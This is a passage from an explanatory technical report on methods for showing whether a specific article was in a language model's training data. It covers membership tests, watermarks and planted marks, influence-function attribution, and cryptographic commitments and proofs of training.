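Membership tests can err in both directions on near-copies. When Duan and colleagues replaced a single token in training texts with a random one, the plain loss test flagged none of them as members. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests often flagged non-members that closely resembled a member. They describe how a developer could use these false positives in court to discredit an auditor. If the model trained on an aggregator's edited copy of our article, the test might miss it, or might flag the publisher's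 version even though that exact text was never in the data.

### The missing false positive rate

A publisher that accuses a developer of training on its article has to show its test's false positive rate, which is the probability that the test would flag the article if the developer had trained the model without it. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that ordinary membership inference cannot establish this rate for a commercial model. To measure it, the publisher would need to train such models itself, but it doesn't know the rest of the training data or the training method, and could not afford the computing.

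Testing the model on the publisher's other unused articles does not reliably give the false positive rate for our article. Suppose half of all models trained without our article would still predict it well, but all of them would predict the other articles badly. A test on the other articles would suggest a false positive rate of zero, when the true rate for our article is 50%.

The publisher could reduce the differences in topic and style by comparing articles from just before and just after the developer's stated cut-off date. But this tests only articles from a short period. If the developer last crawled the site a year before the cut-off, none of the tested articles would be in the training set, even if the model had trained on thousands of older ones.

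If the model is open, an auditor may be able to train a suitable reference model. Banaei and colleagues found that a model trained on the same data in a different order was nearly as useful as their ideal reference. However, an auditor who has all that data could usually just search it for the article.

### Dataset inference over many texts

Dataset inference tests a whole collection at once. Each document adds a little evidence, and the random differences between documents partly average out. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, the AUC rose from 0.767 for one document to 0.990 for groups of 20. With 13 matched pairs, a test at the 5% significance level had an 80% chance of detecting training. The test needed 87 pairs when the only reference was the public version of the model from before the last training phase.

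Those pairs came from a coin flip, and publishers rarely have pairs like that. Maini and colleagues, who developed dataset inference for language models, suggested comparing published texts with drafts the author kept private. If the model predicts the published versions much better, it probably trained on them.

Zhang and colleagues raise two objections. Editors improve an article before publication, so a model may find the final version easier to predict even if it never trained on it. Publication also changes what other people write. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked Harry Potter's name at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still predict the published text better than a version about Leo Osborne, because Wikipedia has so much about Harry Potter. Similarly, other sites may have quoted our publisher's articles but not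 its unpublished drafts.

### Marks chosen at random before publication

A publisher can avoid both problems by adding a random mark that no reader has any reason to repeat. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news site that adds a random nine-digit number to each article. To test a model later, the publisher could compute the model's loss on the real number and on 999 other random numbers, then rank them. If no copy of the marked article was in the training data, the real number is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The probability that it ranks in the best ten is therefore 1%. In general, if X is the set of possible marks and the test flags a mark that ranks in the best k:

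false positive rate ≤ k / |X|

This limit holds for any model because the randomness comes from the publisher's draw. The publisher needs no reference model, but it must be able to prove that it drew the number fairly before publication. Otherwise it could test many numbers on the finished model and claim that it had originally drawn the one with the lowest loss.

A positive result shows that a marked copy was in the training data, though that copy might have come from the aggregator's site. The result doesn't apply to unmarked articles.

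A model may not learn a random number from a single article, so a publisher who uses one as a mark usually has to repeat it. Meeus and colleagues proposed copyright traps, long passages of text that a publisher inserts many times. Wei and colleagues proposed adding the same random string to many documents. Repetition also makes a mark easier for a developer to find and delete.

Another kind of watermark affects the wording. A secret random key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and a language model writes the text with a slight preference for green ones. If a model trained on that text also overuses green tokens, the owner can calculate how unlikely that excess would be by chance. Zhang and colleagues cite detection with as little as 5% of the training text watermarked, but no newspaper supplies 5% of a large web corpus. To use this method, a newspaper would also have to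 let a language model rewrite its articles.

### Fictitious facts as marks

Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, tried to make marks that a model could learn without exact repetition. They invented a dish called Heritage Pie and randomly chose its country (Argentina) and three ingredients (pheasant, okra and papaya). A language model then wrote many different texts about it. To test a model, they compared its loss on the invented facts with its losses on 1,000 versions with other countries and ingredients:

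z = (loss on the real mark − average loss on the alternatives) / standard deviation of those losses

A z-score below about −1.7 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05. (The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the model had not trained on the mark.)

The researchers added three kinds of marks to 10 million tokens of the Dolma corpus and checked which marks different filters would catch. The exact filter removes long passages that appear in several documents, and the near-copy filter compares whole documents. For the targeted filter, they imagined a developer who looks for runs of words with an unusual combination of frequency and predictability.

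| Mark | Exact filter | Near-copy filter | Targeted filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string of 10 characters, 10 copies | Passed | Passed | Caught |
| Identical text of 100 tokens, 25 copies | About half removed | Passed | Caught |
| 25 different texts about one invented fact | Passed | Passed | Passed |

The random strings passed the exact filter because they were too short for it to detect. The first two kinds passed the near-copy filter because they were small parts of longer documents. The Heritage Pie texts were separate documents, but their wording differed enough to pass that filter too.

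Cui and colleagues did not test their marks against an ordinary quality filter, like the ones that removed most of the pages from Olmo 3's data. They suggest hiding the marks from human readers of a web page, but a text extraction program might discard the hidden text before any quality filter ran. A newspaper would have another reason to hesitate, because it would be publishing false statements.

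In small models trained on 100 million tokens, the mark became reliably detectable with 256 or more documents. Adding more ordinary text weakened it. The researchers then continued training a 7-billion-parameter model on another 100 million tokens, including 1,000 texts about Heritage Pie. The z-score was −5.4, and still −4.6 after further training on trivia questions. Asked about the pie, the model gave the correct details 76.5% of the time. A publisher could therefore test a commercial model by asking it questions, even if it doesn't return token probabilities.

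The mark made up at least 0.5% of the text in that experiment. The same share of Olmo 3's main training mix would be about 30 billion tokens, probably more than any newspaper has ever published. Cui and colleagues expect the method to work in larger models because they can learn rare facts from few examples, but their experiments don't show how many copies a full training run would need.

### Extraction of long passages

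A model sometimes reproduces a text word for word. If our publisher enters the opening of its article and the model continues with several paragraphs of the original, it is implausible that the match is due to chance. Zhang and colleagues treat this as another ranking test. If all the plausible continuations are about equally likely in advance, the false positive rate is roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations.

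If a model continues "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8", that is no evidence that it was trained on a particular page, because there is only one obvious continuation. A news report could continue in more ways than anyone can count, so the false positive rate for a long and distinctive passage should be close to zero.

In 2025, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues extracted memorized pieces of copyrighted books from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. If a model reproduces a long passage from the middle of a novel, that is good evidence that the passage was in its training data, but it does not show that the whole book was there, since the model could have learned a popular passage from quotations on websites. A correct summary of the book is much weaker evidence, because the model could have trained on reviews or a Wikipedia page about it.

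Models reproduce only a small part of what they train on. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that their test rated most likely to be in the training set, of which 713 were. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. Even for the training text that was easiest to extract, the probability was about 1 in 100,000. A 90% chance of seeing that continuation at least once would require about 230,000 attempts.

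### An audit for fine-tuning data

Companies often fine-tune an existing model on a few thousand specialist documents. *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents the Distribution Provenance Audit, a method for the owner of such a collection who suspects that someone has used it and tried to hide it. In one example, a medical website suspects that a company trained a model on its patients' conversations with doctors, while the company says it used only conversations generated by ChatGPT.

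The audit needs only the model's answers. It starts with blank or very general prompts, so that the questions do not steer the model towards the owner's subject. It then makes new prompts from altered versions of the answers, and by default collects 2,000 answers in total. Finally, it compares these with the owner's data:

similarity = similarity of meaning / penalty for differences in vocabulary

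Both parts of the similarity score give more weight to words that are unusually common in the data. The real medical conversations and the ones from ChatGPT had a similarity of meaning of 0.727 and a vocabulary penalty of 1.238, for an overall similarity of 0.587. The audit repeatedly resamples the model's answers and the owner's data to calculate a 95% confidence interval for their similarity, and reports evidence of use if the lower end of that interval is above 0.5.

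Huang and colleagues tested three models on two medical datasets and one dataset of American court decisions. They also tried to evade the audit by paraphrasing the training data, or by training one model on the data and using it to teach another. Averaged over a range of thresholds that worked well, the audit had a true positive rate of 95.62% and a false positive rate of 4.38%.

This false positive rate is less reliable than one from a random draw because it depends on three comparison datasets, and the researchers chose the thresholds after seeing how well those datasets separated. In the main results, they also measured false positives by comparing models trained on the owner's data with someone else's dataset. A test fairer to an accused company would compare models trained on another medical website's conversations with the owner's data.

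The audit also cannot identify individual documents. In one experiment, the researchers split the owner's data in half, trained a model on one half and audited it with the other. The similarity was still above the threshold. This is useful if the owner doesn't know which records someone took, but it means a positive result can support a claim about a source even when none of the submitted documents were in the training set. Huang and colleagues add that the evidence weakens if the owner's data is only a small part of the training data or closely resembles other data.

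### What a negative result is worth

Suppose our publisher thinks there is a 50% chance that its article was in the training data, and the test of individual documents comes back negative. With a true positive rate of 3.8% and a false positive rate of 1%, the test gives a negative result for 96.2% of documents that were in the training data and 99% of those that were not. The result therefore lowers the chance that the article was included only from 50% to 49.3%.

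A test of a whole collection is more informative. If the test has an 80% chance of detecting training and a 5% false positive rate, a negative result lowers the probability that the model was trained on the collection from 50% to about 17%. This assumes a good reference model, well-matched documents, and that any training on the collection left as strong a trace as in the experiment. But Banaei and colleagues found that documents from early in the training phase they studied kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end of that phase.

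If a test does not detect an article's random mark, the developer may not have used the article, the model may not have learned the mark, or a filter may have deleted the mark and left the article in the training data. A detected mark or a long extracted passage can support a claim that a text was in the training set without the developer's help, but a developer that wants to prove that a text was not in the set still has to let others search its training files.

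## Tracing a model's output back to training documents

Even if our publisher can show that its article was in a model's training data, the article may have had nothing to do with a particular answer. Suppose a user asks about a local dispute, and the model replies that the city council approved a new stadium by five votes to four. The publisher, whose article reported the vote, could ask three questions about that answer:

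- Which training documents contain the same words?
- Which ones state the same fact?
- Which ones caused the answer, or made it more likely?

Each question may lead to different documents. A page about another city may contain the words "the city council approved a new stadium" without supporting the claim. A rival newspaper may have reported the vote in completely different words. A page can also state the fact without having affected the answer, as with a widely reported election result. Some researchers use the word "attribution" for finding supporting documents, and others use it for finding the documents that influenced the output.

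### Finding the same words

With OLMoTrace, the Allen Institute can answer the first question for its own models. The tool compares a model's answer with the full training data from every stage (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, *OLMoTrace*, 2025). For the largest OLMo 2 model, that data is 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

Reading all of that for each answer would take far too long, so the system uses an index called a suffix array. The index lists every position in the corpus, sorted in dictionary order by the text that starts there. A program can look up a phrase by repeatedly halving the list, so even a single list of 4.6 trillion positions would take only about 42 steps. If the phrase is not in the corpus, the search ends where it would have been, and one of the two neighbouring entries shares the longest opening with it. Searching this way from each token of the answer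 finds the longest match that starts at that token.

The system ignores matches that run past the end of a sentence or lie inside a longer match. It then multiplies the overall frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products, which favours long and unusual wording. For an answer of 458 tokens, it keeps 23 matches. It retrieves up to ten documents for each match and ranks them with BM25, a standard search formula that scores documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. In a test on 98 conversations, finding the matches and retrieving the documents took 4.46 seconds on average.

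Readers can trace most of the web documents to their original addresses only because the Allen Institute kept both the text and the addresses. Another developer could build the same kind of index if it still had its full training data.

Even with good records, OLMoTrace may not show our publisher's page. If 200 documents contain the matching words, the system picks ten at random, so each has a 5% chance of appearing. An exact search also misses reworded text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupted the match, leaving only fragments that many files shared, and the true source no longer ranked first.

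Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the output, or even as evidence for it. In one of their examples, the model's sentence about the Space Needle and the 1962 World's Fair matched ten retrieved documents, and the model could have learned the phrase from any of them.

### How influence functions estimate cause

The clearest test of cause, retraining the model without a document, is usually too expensive. Influence functions estimate its result instead. Koh and Liang adapted them from statistics to deep learning in 2017. In the version that Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give, the influence of a training document z on an answer q is:

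influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

L is the loss, as in membership tests, and ∇L is its gradient, a list with one number for each parameter that shows how the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. If the gradients of the document and the answer point in similar directions, training on the document also makes the answer more likely. H, the Hessian, describes how steeply the loss curves as the parameters change. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which the loss curves steeply, because a single document can't move the model far that way. A positive score means the model would probably predict the answer less well without the document.

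Suppose a model has only two parameters. The answer's gradient is (2, 1), document A's is (3, 0) and document B's is (0, 3). Without H, we multiply the matching entries and add the products, which gives A a score of 6 and B a score of 3. If the loss curves ten times as sharply for the first parameter as for the second, A's score falls to 0.6 and B becomes more influential.

For a model with 8 billion parameters, H would have 64 quintillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The simplest methods leave it out and compare only gradients. Others estimate it from the gradients of many examples. K-FAC, one of the most accurate methods, builds each layer's part of H from two much smaller matrices.

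The gradients also take up a lot of space. TrackStar, a Google DeepMind method described in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024), compressed each one to 65,536 numbers. The index for 365 million passages still took up 87 terabytes. At the same size per document, the 3.15 billion web documents in Olmo 3's training mix would need about 750 terabytes.

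The formula assumes that training stopped at a minimum of the loss, which it rarely does with large models. Sindlinger and colleagues add that the usual fixes for this problem change what the formula measures. Removing one document at a time can also miss the combined effect of several documents. If the publisher's article, the aggregator's copy and the blogger's copy were all in the training data, removing any one of them would leave the other two. Each could have almost no influence by this measure, even if the model learned about the vote only from the text they share.

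Researchers can check the estimates by retraining, but Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) point out in *DATE-LM* that even approximate versions of this check need hundreds of training runs. Chang and colleagues used a check that needs less computation, called a tail-patch test. They trained the finished model for one more step on a single document and measured how much more likely the answer became. This shows the effect of training on the document again, which may be small if the model already learned a lot from it the first time.

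### Influential documents that do not state the fact

Chang and colleagues tested TrackStar on an 8-billion-parameter model they had trained on C4, a web corpus. They chose 5,415 facts, such as the country where a college is located, and ranked all 365 million passages in C4 for each fact. For comparison, they ranked the passages with BM25 and with Gecko, which compares embeddings. They used a separate model to check whether each highly ranked passage stated the fact.

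| Ranking method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability in the tail-patch test |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

The ordinary search methods were much better at finding passages that stated the fact, but TrackStar's passages had more than twice as much effect on the model. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, even sentences known to state the fact raised its probability by only 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for TrackStar's choices. The test may favour TrackStar somewhat, because TrackStar ranks documents by their gradients and a training step follows the document's gradient.

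Some of the passages TrackStar ranked as influential look odd. When the model correctly placed the Munich Symphony Orchestra in Germany, the top passage was about a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. When the model wrongly answered that something called "Présent" was in English, the third-ranked passage was a notice repeating that an entry was available only in English and other languages. Such a passage can make "English" a more likely answer to any question about languages. Other results were noise, such as an advertisement for a comics podcast that ranked first for a question about the city where Cadillac was founded.

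The overlap between influential and supporting passages grew as the models got larger and trained on more text, so it may be greater in today's models.

Sindlinger and colleagues used retraining to test how much a model's correct answers depend on the text that supports them. They trained one small model on English Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. For less common names, they also removed sentences that mentioned only one part. Accuracy on 3,221 facts fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The filter may have missed some sentences, and the model could sometimes guess correctly because it chose from a list of answers. Still, many correct answers did not depend on the sentences that most obviously supported them.

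The first model had learned 261 facts that the second had not, so the removed text clearly mattered for those facts. Yet among the ten sentences that K-FAC rated most influential for each fact, only 19% mentioned both parts of the fact, while 66% mentioned just one. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that errors in influence estimates could lead to unfair compensation or unwarranted blame.

### When many documents report the same fact

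Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a model on invented facts, so they knew which documents the model had learned each one from. When each fact appeared in one document, TRAK, a widely used method based on gradients, found the right document about 90% of the time. When each fact appeared in 50 differently worded documents, TRAK found fewer than 10% of them, and a method related to K-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. A vote that fifty newspapers reported would be similarly hard to trace. Adding irrelevant documents that looked like the test questions reduced TRAK's score almost to zero.

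The researchers found two reasons for the failures. Most methods average over all tokens in a document, though only a few state the fact. The usual loss also scales each token's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. If the model gives "Poland" a probability of 0.99, that word keeps only 1% of its possible weight, even though it is the word that matters. Removing this factor and counting only the highest-scoring tokens increased the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

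A retraining test on another dataset confirmed part of the improvement. Removing the documents that the best method ranked highest lowered the retrained model's accuracy by 46%, compared with 30% when the documents were ranked by the same method without the changes. But the main experiments used fine-tuning and single-token answers. Someone also has to choose how many tokens to count, and in a real dispute there are no known correct answers to guide that choice.

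BM25 did well in that benchmark because the invented facts contained distinctive words. Jiao and colleagues removed this advantage by replacing names in the supporting documents, such as changing Microsoft to Google. On the largest model they tested, BM25 then ranked 31% of the supporting documents in its top 50, compared with 63% for the best gradient method. Comparing the model's internal states for the question and the document did as well as the best gradient method and took less computation. No method was best on every task in the benchmark.

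The methods also give different results. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 of them on seven fine-tuned models. Agreement was moderate between methods that used the same kind of information, such as gradients or shared words, but low between methods that used different kinds, where it also varied with the task. In a dispute, our publisher and the developer could each look for a published method that produced the ranking they wanted.

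### Models trained to name their sources

Some researchers have tried to train models to cite their training documents. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024), each training document has a unique identifier, and the model learns to answer with the identifier of a supporting document. Training has two stages, and the second uses only some of the documents, so the researchers can test whether the model also cites the others. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) applies a similar two-stage method to Wikipedia, Common Crawl and scientific papers. In both, the model predicts the citation just as it predicts the rest of the answer, so the citation could also be wrong.

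*DebugLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, March 2026) traces outputs to whole datasets rather than individual documents. The team trained two models on five datasets, including medical conversations and questions about invented authors. They included each example in two versions, one with the ordinary question and answer and one with a special marker before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer. A developer can later add the marker to any question, and the model will output an answer followed by a dataset tag.

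The researchers tested the models on questions held back from training. They compared DebugLM with a separate, much smaller model trained to sort answers by dataset.

| Correct tags | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| DebugLM, average of five datasets | 95.9% | 95.7% |
| Separate classifier, average of five datasets | 98.0% | 98.6% |
| DebugLM, TruthfulQA only | 84.8% | 90.2% |
| Separate classifier, TruthfulQA only | 92.1% | 96.3% |

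DebugLM did worst on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, with both Llama and Qwen. Mo and colleagues suggest that the TruthfulQA answers lack a distinctive style.

A tag counts as correct if it names the dataset the test question came from, which does not show that the dataset caused the answer. The separate classifier scored higher without access to the larger model's parameters, so a system can choose the right tag just by recognising the kind of text. Llama and Qwen had also trained on huge amounts of untagged text before the experiment. If a model used that earlier text to answer a medical question, it would probably still give the medical dataset's tag. To test for cause, the researchers would have had to retrain the models without each dataset.

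Mo and colleagues checked whether DebugLM relied on the format of the questions. It still gave mostly correct tags when they turned open questions into multiple choice, and it was right every time on new questions about the invented authors. The model therefore probably had not just memorised the wording, but it could still have recognised the subject.

In another test, each question needed information from two sources. The researchers generated ten answers to each question and counted a success if both correct tags appeared at least once. DebugLM succeeded more than 99% of the time, but the score did not penalise wrong tags.

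DebugLM also worked with 199 separate tags for the invented authors, which is closer to what a rights holder would want. Mo and colleagues leave open whether the method could handle millions of overlapping sources. A developer can't add it to a finished model without further training, and a dishonest developer could train a model to give false tags.

### Giving credit and proving influence

In *Attribution in the Age of AI*, an essay that Creative Commons published in July, Hardinges and Bejan (2026) argue that missing credit is not an inevitable result of how AI works. Their first reason is that many AI systems now retrieve web pages or a user's files before they answer, and can link each claim to a retrieved passage. They acknowledge that systems do this inconsistently, and cite a study in which leading models with web search gave no sources in more than 30% of their responses.

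Their optimism is reasonable for retrieved pages. The system can log which pages it fetched, and a developer can test whether a page affected the answer by asking the same question again without it. This takes very little computation compared with retraining a model. But a link to a retrieved page gives no information about the training data. If the model retrieves a rival paper's report of the council vote, it will credit that paper, even if it first learned about the vote from our publisher.

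*A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) describes attribution to training data as still largely unsolved. It adds that some payments may not need attribution, because a blanket licence can pay creators without tracing each answer. *What's a Credit Worth?* (2026), a study of AI-generated music, supports blanket licensing for now. It reports that two attribution methods can rank musicians similarly but give them scores that differ by orders of magnitude, which matters if the scores determine their pay. Developers would then also have a reason to keep the scores low. *FU-AUTHOR* (Keating, Torp and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary further training can shift the scores away from authors while the model still imitates their style.

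An influence score is therefore weak evidence about a single work. It can suggest which documents to examine, but *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026), a paper on tracing the outputs of image generators, warns that such scores alone do not establish copying or a right to compensation. If the model states the result of the council vote in its own words, no current method can reliably show that our publisher's article was the cause.

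A long word-for-word passage is much better evidence, both that the article was in the training data and that it influenced the output. If the passage didn't come from the user's prompt or a retrieved page, and a search of the full training data finds it only in the article and its copies, it supports a claim that the article's text caused the output. It doesn't show which copy the model learned from.

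Retraining can provide direct evidence when the training run is small, such as fine-tuning on a few thousand documents. The developer would have to remove every copy and rewritten version of the article, because the model could learn the same answer from any that remained. The developer would also have to train several models with the article and several without it, since two models trained on identical data can give different answers by chance.

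## Proving that the records match the training run

A developer can give an auditor a list of training documents that looks complete and well organised but is false. The developer might have deleted our publisher's article before the audit. Or the list might accurately describe an earlier training run and omit data that the developer added for the released model. The auditor therefore needs evidence that nobody has changed the records since training, and that the developer trained this model on the recorded data. Detecting later changes is easy, but connecting the records to a particular model is much harder.

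### Fixing the list with one hash

Before training starts, the developer makes a commitment by hashing the list and either publishing the hash or leaving it with a third party. If the developer later changes even one character of the list, the hash no longer matches. The hash only helps if someone else holds it. OriginBlame also links its records with hashes, but a developer who edits its own private files can recompute those hashes.

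With one hash of a whole corpus, an auditor would need the whole corpus to check anything. A Merkle tree solves this problem. For four documents, it works like this:

1. The developer hashes each document, which gives h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄.
2. It joins h₁ and h₂ and hashes the result to get h₁₂, then does the same with h₃ and h₄ to get h₃₄.
3. It joins h₁₂ and h₃₄, hashes the result, and publishes this final hash, called the root.

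To prove that document 3 is in the set, the developer supplies the document, h₄ and h₁₂. The auditor hashes the document, combines the result with h₄, combines that with h₁₂, and checks whether the final hash equals the published root. The auditor never sees the other three documents.

Proving that one document is in a committed set of 2³⁰ documents (about 1.07 billion) takes 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. Each doubling of the corpus adds only one hash to the proof.

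The hashes can cover source and rights records as well as the text. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, hash each training example together with its source, its licence and a code for the software that processed it. If a developer later changed a licence from "all rights reserved" to "CC BY", the root would change too.

Only someone with the tree can produce these proofs, so the publisher still depends on the developer's cooperation.

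### Proving that a text is absent

The developer can also use a Merkle tree to prove that a document is absent, provided the documents are sorted by hash. The publisher hashes its article, and the result falls between two neighbouring entries in the sorted list. The developer reveals those two entries and proves their positions, which takes at most 60 hashes, or 1,920 bytes. Since the entries are next to each other, the article's hash is not in the list.

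Someone has to confirm that the whole list is in order, because otherwise the article could be elsewhere in it. The developer also has to sort the list by the hash of the text alone. If the hash also covered the source and licence, the publisher could not work out where its article belongs.

Even a valid proof of this kind is almost useless to the publisher, because changing one character produces a completely different hash. The developer could prove that the publisher's exact text is absent from the corpus even if the corpus contains nearly all of it.

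The developer could catch some of these copies by building the tree from hashes of every overlapping run of 50 tokens instead of every document. For the 5.93 trillion tokens in Olmo 3's training mix, each path would grow only to 43 hashes, but the bottom level alone would take up about 190 terabytes. The larger tree would still miss a thorough rewrite. The commitment is more useful alongside a search of the training files, because the searcher can check that the files are the ones the developer committed to.

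### A log that nobody can quietly edit

Hashes can protect a log in a similar way. If each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, changing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. In January 2026, Ojewale and colleagues proposed a tamper-evident audit trail of this kind. It would link the released parameters to a dataset version, training settings detailed enough to repeat the run, and the test results and approvals behind the release.

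The trail would also cover models that pass from one organisation to another. For example, a bank that fine-tunes another company's model would record the exact version it started from, where it got it and any licence restrictions. An auditor investigating the bank's model could then ask the original developer for its part of the trail. The proposal comes with a Python library for adding such logs to existing software.

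A tamper-evident log preserves whatever people wrote in it, including mistakes and lies. If an engineer never recorded a dataset, the log won't show it. Similarly, a developer could create a Merkle root or a signed C2PA manifest for a clean corpus and then train on a different one.

### Re-running parts of the training

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a method called proof-of-training-data, which lets an auditor check which data produced a model using less computation than repeating the whole training run. The developer gives the auditor the training data in order, the code and settings, and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters saved during training. The auditor then makes three kinds of check.

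Before training, the developer hashes every document, joins the hashes with a random number and hashes the result to get a seed. The seed determines both the model's starting parameters and the order of the data. If the developer later removes our article from the list, the seed changes and produces a completely different order, which won't match the checkpoints.

A model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on. The auditor samples documents from each stretch of training and checks that this improvement peaks at the next checkpoint, a pattern that invented checkpoints don't have.

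**Repetition.** The auditor loads one checkpoint, trains it on the listed data and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

Choi and colleagues tested the method on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens, saving 18 checkpoints. They also found the memory effect in Pythia models with up to a billion parameters. If the auditor samples 1% of the documents, the new tests for order and memory take about 1.3% as much compute as the original training. Repeating any of the 18 stretches of training adds about 5.6% each.

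The method is weakest at detecting small, unlisted additions to the training data, which is what our publisher most needs it to do. Choi and colleagues secretly added computer code to one stretch of training, equal to 5% of that stretch's data. The memory test missed the code because an auditor can't sample documents that aren't on the list. Repeating the stretch exposed the code, and an unusually large change in the parameters showed which stretch to repeat. But the added code was about 25 million tokens long, and our article has only about 1,300. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations.

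If the added data were too small to cause a visible jump, the auditor would have to choose stretches of training at random. If only one of the 18 stretches contained extra data and the auditor repeated two, the chance of including the right one would be 11%. Even then, the auditor would catch the addition only if the repeated result differed noticeably from the original.

The auditor also needs suitable hardware and access to the developer's data, code and parameters, which a company may be unwilling to give. The method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the model generates some of the data during training, so the developer can't commit to it beforehand.

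### Different data that produces nearly the same steps

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes a more basic problem with training logs. At each step, the software averages the gradients of all the examples in a batch and uses the average to adjust the model. Two different batches can have almost the same average. A developer could therefore commit "data forging" by replacing every batch in its log that contained our article with a batch that didn't, while keeping the original checkpoints. An auditor who repeated the logged steps would get nearly the same parameters and might conclude that the developer never used the article.

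Thudi and colleagues proved that forging becomes easier as batches get larger. They also tested forging on a small model that recognizes handwritten digits. To forge a training step, they assembled many random batches without the unwanted image and chose the one whose result was closest to the original. With batches of 1,000 images, the remaining difference in the parameters was around 10⁻⁶.

Whether forging would fool an auditor depends on how much error the auditor allows. Graphics chips can add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, so even an honest developer's training steps don't always repeat exactly. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured these errors and compared them with the errors from forging.

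Forging was easy to detect when every example in a batch had to be replaced. Forged steps had errors at least 10,000 times those of honest steps at two common levels of numerical precision, and about 100 times at a third, bfloat16. When only one example was replaced, some forged steps had errors nearly 100,000 times as large as those of honest steps, but with bfloat16 and batches of 100, some had errors no larger than honest ones.

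Our article is closer to the single-example case. Developers usually train large language models in bfloat16 or a similar format, with very large batches. In Olmo 3's main training phase, the article would make up about 0.03% of the tokens in one batch, so replacing it would hardly change the average. But the largest model that Suliman and colleagues tested had 5.7 million parameters, and either kind of error might differ in a model a thousand times larger.

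A strict auditor could demand an exact match, since Suliman and colleagues got zero error when they turned off the chip's automatic tuning and used the same hardware and software. But on a different chip, errors reached 10⁻⁶ even in honest runs. An auditor who set the limit at 10⁻⁸ after testing only one type of chip could wrongly accuse an honest developer.

Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, argue that forgeries should be detectable for another reason. They prove that, under certain conditions, the set of examples that could replace a given one shrinks very quickly as the auditor allows less error. Its size is at most proportional to

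ε^((d − r)/2)

where ε is the allowed error, d is the number of values that describe an example, and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. With an ε of 0.01 and a d − r of 20, this is 10⁻²⁰. A forger would be very unlikely to find a replacement by chance and would probably have to construct one, which might look odd to an auditor. But the theory treats examples as points in a continuous space, so it applies more naturally to images than to text.

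A better defence is for the developer to publish a commitment to the documents and their order before training. Forging works because the developer can choose replacement documents after seeing the parameters at each step, and the commitment prevents these later swaps. Choi and colleagues make forging harder still by deriving the seed from the data, so that changing one document reshuffles all the rest.

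### Proofs that keep the data secret

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince an auditor that it carried out a computation correctly, without revealing the private inputs. For training, the developer would prove that it started from certain parameters, used documents from the committed set and followed the stated procedure at every step. The auditor would not see the documents or the parameters, and would not have to repeat any of the training.

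The developer has to do far more computing to produce the proof than to train the model. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, one of several systems it compares, needed 882 seconds to prove a single training step for an image model with 10.1 million parameters. At that rate, proving the 18,000 steps of the GPT-2 experiment would take six months, without accounting for GPT-2 being 12 times larger than the image model. The paper calls proofs of full training "prohibitively expensive" for the type of language model used today.

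Akgül and colleagues reduced the computation needed by proving only LoRA fine-tuning, as *VeriLoRA* (2025) had done. In LoRA, the developer leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added parameters. Each step took 16.8 or 31.2 seconds to prove, depending on how many parameters they added. At the faster rate, 10,000 steps would take about 47 hours to prove one after another, though several machines can share the work. The system combines the proofs for all the steps into a single proof of about 4 megabytes, which a laptop can check in less than 0.2 seconds.

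The developer can also prove that it respected limits on certain kinds of data, such as a maximum share of medical examples, without revealing which examples it used. The results are promising, but the paper doesn't give the base model's name or size, so it is hard to tell how much more computation larger models would need.

The proof also starts from the finished base model. If our article was in that model's original training data, the developer could still truthfully prove that fine-tuning never used it. The publisher would need to read the claim carefully to notice that it doesn't cover the original training.

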